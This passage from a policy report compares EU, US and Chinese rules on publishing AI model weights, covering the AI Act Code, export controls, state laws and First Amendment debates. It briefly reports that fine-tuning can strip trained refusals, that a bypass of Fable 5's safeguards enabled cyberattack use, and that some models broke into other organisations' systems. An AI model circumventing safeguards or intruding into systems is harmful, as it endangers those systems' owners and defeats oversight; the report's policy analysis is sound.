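The chapter has no separate rules for open-weight models, but several of its rules affect them more than they affect closed models. Developers have to consider how they will distribute the model and how easily people could remove its safeguards. Their testers must try as hard as the likely attackers would, including by fine-tuning the model. If the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the developer must also test whether it withstands fine-tuning. Because trained refusals are too easy to undo to be relied on,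 a developer would have to show that the model is acceptable without them or keep the weights private.

The chapter also requires independent testing in most cases and suggests 20 working days is enough for most tests. Moonshot published K3's weights seven working days after launching the hosted service.

A developer can skip the independent tests if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". This can be a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025, or a later one that has passed the full assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to doubt its safety. The rule partly prevents the baseline from rising with every release, because a competitor's untested new model does not count as a reference model.

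The reporting deadlines suit closed models better than open ones. A developer must give the AI Office its safety report by the day the model reaches the market, though the Office may allow a delay of up to 15 working days if it gets a shorter report first. With that extension, a full report on K3 would have been due on 6 August, ten days after the weights came out. The Office can act earlier, because developers must notify it when they expect to cross the compute threshold, which is sometimes before training begins. It can then ask questions during training, but the answers can affect the release only if it asks before the weights are published.

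### What a developer cannot do afterwards

Once the weights are public, a developer can carry out some of the Code's measures only in part:

| Measure | What the developer can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw or recall the model | Delete its own files and close its service | Retrieve downloaded copies |
| Filter requests and answers | Filter those on its own service | Filter those on other people's copies |
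| Widen access in stages | Stage the release of later models | Return to restricted access |
| Change the model's behaviour | Publish a corrected version | Make anyone install it |
| Monitor use | Watch forums, software sites and known malware, and collect complaints | See private use |
| Report serious incidents | Report the incidents it learns about | Recover an attacker's requests from a private machine |

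Özcan and colleagues concluded that the Code encourages open developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users. That emphasis is sensible, but the Code still requires developers to monitor their models after release. It suggests monitoring methods that need no access to users' machines, and it also requires developers to make it easy for others to report incidents.

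A developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cyberattack and ten for a death. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer of an open model may not learn this until months after the incident, if at all.

Developers do not have to protect weights against theft after publishing them, because anyone can then download them. They are also exempt before publication if a more capable open model is already available.

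### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering developers to reduce risks and imposing fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

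The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The Commission did not name the recipients. It said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

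Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that in October a commissioner confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies mainly sell closed models. By early December there was no public case under the Act against a developer of open-weight models, although some of the 30 or more recipients of requests may well publish weights.

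After the break-ins, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is its strongest power, but recalling an open model would affect only the developer's own distribution. The AI Office also has few staff to look for dangers before a model is published. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to monitor 15 companies, but not thousands of modified models.

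The companies behind the strongest open models have not signed the Code. The list of signatories on the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page includes Mistral, Google and OpenAI, but not Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

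The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU passed in 2026, did not change the exemption. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers the best-documented harm from open models. Its clearest targets are apps and services built to make such images, which officials can find more easily than a model on somebody's computer.

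### Developers outside Europe

The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. The exemption removes that duty, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about a foreign open model until it decides that the model has systemic risk.

A foreign developer can stay out of the EU market by clearly excluding use there. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, with the duties the developer would otherwise have. This means someone still has those duties, but the European company must document a model it didn't train.

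European authorities have used data protection law against an open-weight developer. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek after finding the company's answers to its questions inadequate, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). Data protection law gives a regulator much more power over the company's app, which collects users' data, than over the weights, because a copy of the weights on an Italian computer need not send DeepSeek anything.

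### Independence and control

The EU also wants to use open technology to depend less on foreign suppliers, and the Commission has invited comments on a European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that adopting open models uncritically could replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. The centre, a Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work, says Europe has 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%.

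The two dependencies are not equal, because a European hospital could keep running a Chinese model it had already downloaded, though it would still depend on China for better versions.

The centre proposes that European governments, which spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, favour European open-weight developers where independence matters most, such as in cybersecurity and public services. They would still buy closed models where those were much better. At the same time, the EU would develop release tiers like those Özcan and colleagues proposed, and spend more on defences against models it does not control.

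For now, the two aims rarely conflict. The centre estimates that Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, so buying them adds little danger. The conflict would grow if the policy worked and a European company could publish one of the world's most capable models. A strict tier might then hold back that company while Europeans could still download a similar Chinese model.

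Supporters of open weights object to such controls on practical grounds. During the American debate of July 2026, they repeatedly cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which an open model had helped the defenders, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Their argument applies to Europe too. The centre agrees that Europe needs open models for defence, but it would limit the most capable ones to users who had passed checks. Under that system, such a model could have helped Hugging Face only if the company had obtained access before the attack.

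### The evidence behind the exemption

When legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024, they had little direct evidence about open AI models. The best-known European figures came from a 2021 Commission study, which found that EU companies had invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that such software added €65–95 billion to the European economy. The study supports the general claim that open technology helps growth, but it covered ordinary software, not model weights.

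EU lawmakers also lacked good evidence on risk when they adopted the Act. NTIA's inconclusive report came out a month later, and AISI did not publish its first estimate of the capability gap in hacking until 2026.

Thin evidence was a reasonable basis for excusing small developers from paperwork, because a mistake there does little harm and legislators can correct it. It is a weaker basis for setting the threshold at which safety duties begin. The statement from the Code's drafters said the compute threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but could soon stop identifying the right models. The Commission can change the threshold or add other measures of a model's ability without a new law, but that would come too late for weights already published.

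## United States rules on releasing weights

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an American developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Federal officials have tried to control exports of closed models, first with a general rule and then with a letter to one company, while the White House has promoted open models. California and New York require large developers to disclose how they manage risks, but let them decide which weights to publish.

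### The export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued what became known as the diffusion rule, covering advanced chips and model weights. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). That threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the rule affected no existing model.

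Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely and outside China, Russia and other places under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse applications to send weights to anyone else. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this part of the rule outside the United States.

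The rule exempted weights that counted as "published" under the export regulations, meaning that they were available to the public without limits on passing them on. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. That is a good reason not to control copies already online, but a weaker reason to exempt a model that its developer has not yet published, because a licence could still prevent the first upload.

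If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the rule covered the new model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if the open model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the company would need a licence to export the result after adding 8 × 10²⁵ operations, but not after adding 4 × 10²⁵.

Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, even if their training compute exceeded the threshold. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer needed no licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. In effect, BIS judged closed models against a baseline that included every published model. Withholding an ability from foreigners who can download it achieves little, but the exemption also meant that a single open release, even by a foreign company, could lift American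 controls on many closed models.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

Developers had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. Later accounts disagree about whether this repealed the rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the rule as defunct, while Reddie, writing in June 2026, described the control on weights as unenforced.

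The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department had published two versions, writing on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission and in a PDF that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

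BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The repeal was easy to miss because the new rule mainly concerned Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and the BIS press release (2026) did not mention the repeal. The control on weights had remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

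### The AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open weights (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It argues that startups can use open models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies can use them without sharing sensitive data, and that academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and calls for leading models "founded on American values". The plan lets developers decide whether to release their weights.

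Most of the proposed measures concern computing power. Cloud companies often require long contracts for large amounts of computing, which few universities or startups can afford. The plan proposes markets where buyers could purchase computing time for immediate or future use, as traders do with other commodities. It would also give researchers more access to companies' computers, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme. NTIA, which a year earlier had advised the government to monitor open weights, would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

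The plan doesn't estimate any of the benefits. It calls for national-security assessments of AI elsewhere, but the passage on open weights doesn't require a model to pass any test before release or identify any finding that would change the policy. The help with computing also may not lead to more open models, since a startup could use cheaper computing to train a model it never publishes.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

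On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reddie reports that the order followed a warning from an Amazon researcher that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the bypass technique also worked on models that had been on sale for months. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

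In a second letter two weeks later, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5, but that model was back in use by July, when Hugging Face asked it for help after the attack on the company's systems.

The letter of 12 June gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the second ground, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but finds no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

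The law firm also questions whether using a hosted model is an export at all. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on an American server was not an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce exceeded its powers.

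### Why the same theory does not reach published weights

To control an export, BIS needs to show that the regulations cover the item and that someone has exported it. It is doubtful that a hosted model is exported, because foreign users get answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Export is easy to establish for published weights because, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. But published software normally falls outside the regulations, so a court ruling that access to Fable 5 was an export would not help the government control an open model.

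BIS could try to act before publication by arguing that the weights remain a controlled item until they become public, and that uploading them needs a licence. The government took a similar position on encryption software in the 1990s, and the courts never finally settled the matter.

Commerce eased the order on Mythos 5 by naming partners who could use it, but that remedy would not work for open weights because a public download cannot be limited to a list. A licence requirement covering every foreign person would therefore amount to a ban on publication. A Just Security article on software exports similarly argues that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work,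 but only at "the right chokepoints". The last such point for an American open model is the first upload of its weights.

### Voluntary tests and the exemption for open models

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed the executive order that led to August's unpublished framework for voluntary reviews. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). But on 4 August officials told industry executives that they were considering extending it to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). As far as is publicly known, they had not done so by early December.

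The administration has not explained the exemption. Supporters of the exemption can point to competition with China. An article in Just Security argues that ending American work on open weights would not slow Chinese progress, and would lead universities, startups and foreign governments to build on Chinese models instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. It also argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to stop abuse, which would shift attention from publishing weights to hosting models.

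These arguments are stronger against a ban than against testing. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of the models' ordinary use. Testing before release also matters more when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed that a useful first test doesn't have to delay a release for long.

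A stronger reason for open developers to stay out of the framework is that a voluntary review may not remain voluntary in practice. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another American developer said it was limiting the launch of its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer called this a "short-term step" and expected wider access within weeks. A company with a hosted service can agree to such a request and still earn money from the first customers, but an open developer would have to postpone publication, perhaps while foreign competitors published similar models.

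Companies made further voluntary commitments on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so auditors may examine how they prepare for a release, but neither commitment limits what a company can publish.

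### A Senate power to block releases

Two Republican senators, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, are negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would go much further. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. These terms come from Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report based on four people close to the talks. In mid-September there was no public text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who would test the models.

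The bill would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. If the standard for "most advanced" rises over time, as in the EU, the bill might not cover open models that trail the leaders by some months. If the standard is a fixed level of ability, the bill would soon cover those models too.

Anthropic's draft bill partly addresses this question by setting fixed limits on expected damage, deaths and injuries. Neither proposal had become law by early December. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which are the only American statutes aimed at developers of the most capable models.

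### California and New York

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. A developer that releases the weights of a new model above the law's compute threshold must publish the same transparency report as one that launches a closed service. Developers above the revenue limit must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and follow a published safety plan. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can stop the release.

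Meta, Google and Nvidia exceed the revenue limit, so their duties for an open model depend on its training compute. Google can publish a small open model without a transparency report, even if the law covers its largest closed models. A laboratory with revenue below the limit still has to publish a basic report and tell the state about critical safety incidents if it crosses the compute threshold.

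Some of these duties do little once the weights are public. The safety plan must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, which no longer applies to a model's weights after publication. Companies must also report unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, but downloading an open model requires no authorisation. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, so private copies cause the same problem as under the EU's rules.

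New York came close to regulating releases more directly. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the prohibition and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In both states, a developer that releases its weights openly will have to disclose a good deal about a dangerous model but may still publish it.

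### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. If publishing weights is speech, a rule that requires permission to publish them is a prior restraint.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required a licence to post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the program's source code was speech because programmers use code to exchange ideas. It also ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew this decision so that it could rehear the case, but the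 government relaxed the rules before a new ruling. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it said the government's security interests could still justify some limits.

In a third case, in 2001, an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed. The Supreme Court has never decided how far the law can limit the publication of source code or model weights.

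Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because people use code to communicate, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The distinction is a strong one, because nobody can learn an idea by reading Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers the way a programmer can learn how an encryption method works by reading Bernstein's code.

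The opposing case, that the First Amendment protects open models, depends less on whether anyone can read the weights. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that language models are built from human expression and model it, so they should count as "pure speech" with the strongest protection. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, and on a developer's right to make editorial choices about training data and safeguards. The Abundance Institute told NTIA in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and use of open models.

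Others think a model's answers do not count as its developer's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. It still predicts that the First Amendment will rule out some laws on AI. Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, compares AI outputs to loudspeakers and other tools that help people speak or listen, which receive weaker protection. That may be the most useful comparison for weights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, even though ink and paper are not speech. A court could likewise decide that weights are not speech and still strike down a rule that kept people from using them to write or learn.

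### What a licensing system would need

The level of protection determines how much the government would have to prove. If a court treated a licensing rule as aimed at the content of speech, the government would need a compelling reason and could restrict no more than necessary. If the court treated the rule as aimed at what a model does, such as breaking into computers, the test would be less demanding, but the government would still have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way", as the Supreme Court put it in a 1994 case about cable television.

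That requirement resembles an estimate of marginal risk. Suppose officials block an American model while a foreign open model with the same hacking skills is already available. The developer could argue that the restriction prevents almost no harm, and the government would need evidence of what attackers gain from the American model. But courts often defer to the government's predictions about national security, as the Supreme Court did in January 2025 when it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States.

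A rule with a good purpose can still fail because of its procedure. In a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court set out safeguards for licensing speech, and the judges who ruled for Bernstein found that the encryption rules lacked them. Together with later cases, the decision suggests that a licensing system for weights should have these features:

- **Clear criteria:** Developers can tell which models need a licence and what would justify a refusal.
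- **A short deadline:** Officials cannot block a release simply by failing to decide.
- **A burden on the government:** Officials have to go to court to keep a model unpublished, and prove their case there.
- **A quick ruling:** The court decides before the delay itself does the work of a ban.

The full list applies most clearly when officials judge content. In 2002 the Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without all these safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what people said. The city still needed adequate standards and a way to appeal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems prudent, because otherwise a court could strike down the whole system after officials rely on it.

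A letter like the one to Anthropic would be a poor way to block an open release. It named two models without published technical criteria that other developers could check, and the 2018 export statute exempts most BIS decisions from the usual process for challenging agencies in court. The Senate draft improves on this by allowing a court challenge, but the company would have to bring it, whereas under *Freedman* the government would have to go to court.

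Secret tests would make the first safeguard hard to provide. The August framework's threshold for covered models is classified, which matters less while participation is voluntary. If officials used the same threshold to forbid publication, a developer could not know in advance whether its model would be covered. Officials could instead publish the threshold, keep only the test questions secret, and let a judge examine those in private.

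## China's policy on open weights

China allows and officially encourages its companies to publish model weights. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on the most capable models. Until it finalizes them, companies must register certain transfers of AI technology in advance. The proposal would allow most open releases, but officials would be informed of them beforehand.

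### Why Beijing supports open release

Official documents mainly present openness as a way to speed up innovation and help poorer countries. The government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for strengthening the AI capabilities of the Global South. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". During the conference, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in the city. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), the founders include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia, and China plans about 5,000 training opportunities through regional groups.

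*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. Anyone can download an open model immediately, whereas a loan takes years to arrange. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted in the paper, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. This is Zhang's prediction rather than a government statement, and it may be too confident because users can retrain an open model to follow different norms.

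Company founders and analysts argue that Chinese developers release their models' weights because computing power is scarce. A developer with few chips can publish its model and let others pay to run and improve it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. In 2025 the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI, while their Chinese counterparts together invested under $40 billion. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, since Alibaba and ByteDance also face American chip controls and keep some of their best models closed.

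Cheung and Wang also infer that open weights help domestic chipmakers, which can adapt their hardware and software to a published model without going through Nvidia's programming tools. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so Chinese chipmakers need the help. However, a developer could give Huawei the weights privately instead of publishing them.

The same objection applies to offline use, which matters most to ministries, banks and armies with secret data. Gu Lingyun of Peking University told a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May that open weights were "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". Beijing could secure offline use for the army by ordering a Chinese company to hand over its weights. Publication matters more for the many hospitals, factories and local governments that could not each negotiate a private copy.

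Of these four reasons, only influence abroad appears plainly in official documents, which describe it as aid. It is also the reason that most clearly requires publishing weights worldwide.

### What the existing rules cover

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep illegal content out of what their services generate. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file the algorithm. The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and include no separate procedure for publishing weights.

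A company that downloads Kimi K3 and builds a public chatbot in Shanghai has to follow China's rules for public AI services, but someone who runs the same model privately or outside China generally does not. The rules still affect the weights indirectly, because developers train their models to respect Chinese political limits. The effects of that training remain when the model is used abroad, unless someone removes them by fine-tuning.

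*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the measures also commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. That principle could justify either allowing or blocking a release.

### Proposals for limits

At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting open-source technology into three tiers:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** Developers file information with a regulator.
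- **Strategic and frontier technology:** Export controls apply, and developers must undergo a security assessment.
- **Core technology that affects national security:** Developers in principle do not release it openly, or do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make components of chemical or biological weapons, or whose weights could be used to find security flaws in computer systems. Neither proposal has legal force. The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence has none either; researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote it as a suggestion to legislators.

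In July Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones (The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026)). The talks covered open and closed models. Officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The measures might apply only to future models or never take effect, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). The Financial Times reported that one question was whether foreigners should be able to download the weights.

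### Kimi K3 as a test case

The government was still considering limits when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. By then, the hosted service had been available to Chinese officials for eleven days, and the British and American test results for four. Those results put K3 well behind the leading US models at hacking. Officials may also have seen private results.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as K3. Webster argues that the government could have stopped the release, by law or otherwise, so officials must not have considered the risk unacceptable. A possible reason, a senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang, is that few people have the computing power to run K3 on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already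 has stronger models.

Webster's inference is reasonable, but it depends on officials having made a deliberate decision about K3. They may not have agreed on a policy in time. Blocking the model would also have been embarrassing, because Moonshot was exhibiting it at the conference where Xi praised openness. The release shows that Beijing tolerated K3, but not that anyone in government had found the model safe or would accept a more dangerous one.

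Moonshot published a more dangerous model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, and Beijing allowed that release too. But AISI did not report on the model's hacking ability until December, so officials may not have known how capable it was.

### Two readings of Xi's speech

Some observers took Xi's statement about open source as proof that China had committed to open weights whatever the risks. The timing seemed to support this reading, because Moonshot had launched K3 the day before.

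Webster thinks this reading relies too much on one sentence. Xi offered four views on AI. The first favoured openness, but the second called for more awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a national AI plan of 2017, before the current kind of language model existed, and originally meant sharing technology in general. Webster concludes that Beijing wanted both open models and control, and had not decided how to balance them.

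The full speech supports Webster, although general slogans about security are also weak evidence that a restriction is coming. The export controls that the ministry proposed three months later are better evidence of how Beijing wants to strike the balance.

### The October draft

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft on 16 October that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export catalogue (商务部 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of technologies whose export is restricted.

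Models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for the data most important to national security, would go in the prohibited part. So would high-performance AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. A model trained on the less sensitive category of "important data" would be restricted, whatever its size. For other models, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews, reports that meeting any one of these conditions would be enough for restriction:

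- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, does not, but it ranks in the top ten. The draft would not affect the published versions of these three models because it exempts technology that is already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion weights, but it is closed, so the exemption does not cover it.

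How strictly the draft treats a restricted model depends on how the company shares it. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation:

| How the company shares the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not covered |
| As weights it has already published | Not covered |
| As a new open release | Automatic licence or similar shortcut |
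| As a copy on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| As an unpublished copy on a foreign customer's servers | Normally needs an export licence |

It would therefore be easier for Moonshot to publish its weights than to install a private copy for one foreign bank. This makes more sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies' private technology out of foreign hands than if it is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

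The draft borrows some of Chen's ideas. The ministry describes the exceptions as "tiered and classified" management, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). But Chen wanted a security assessment before companies openly released frontier technology, while the ministry promises to grant permission almost as soon as a company applies.

Even if licences were granted automatically, a company would have to apply before uploading the weights, so officials would know about a release while they could still stop it. The American diffusion rule had no such step for open models. If Beijing later became more worried, it could keep the application requirement and make approval less automatic.

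### What is in force

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Only the registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, a company has had to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The ministry's announcement requires registration, not a licence, although the word "cleared" in that headline suggests an approval.

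The purpose, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), is to learn what companies want to export before the final rules take effect. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of process rule when a government knows little. But the form suits ordinary business deals better than open releases. Its questions are mainly about who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price, while an open release has no single recipient and usually no price. The announcement also contains no request for safety tests.

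The draft supports Webster's view that Beijing wants openness and control together. For now, though, it leans towards openness where publishing weights is concerned.

### What could change the policy

Webster doubts that Beijing will turn against open models once dissidents can use them, though foreign commentators often suggest it will. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the main platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise protests. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run.

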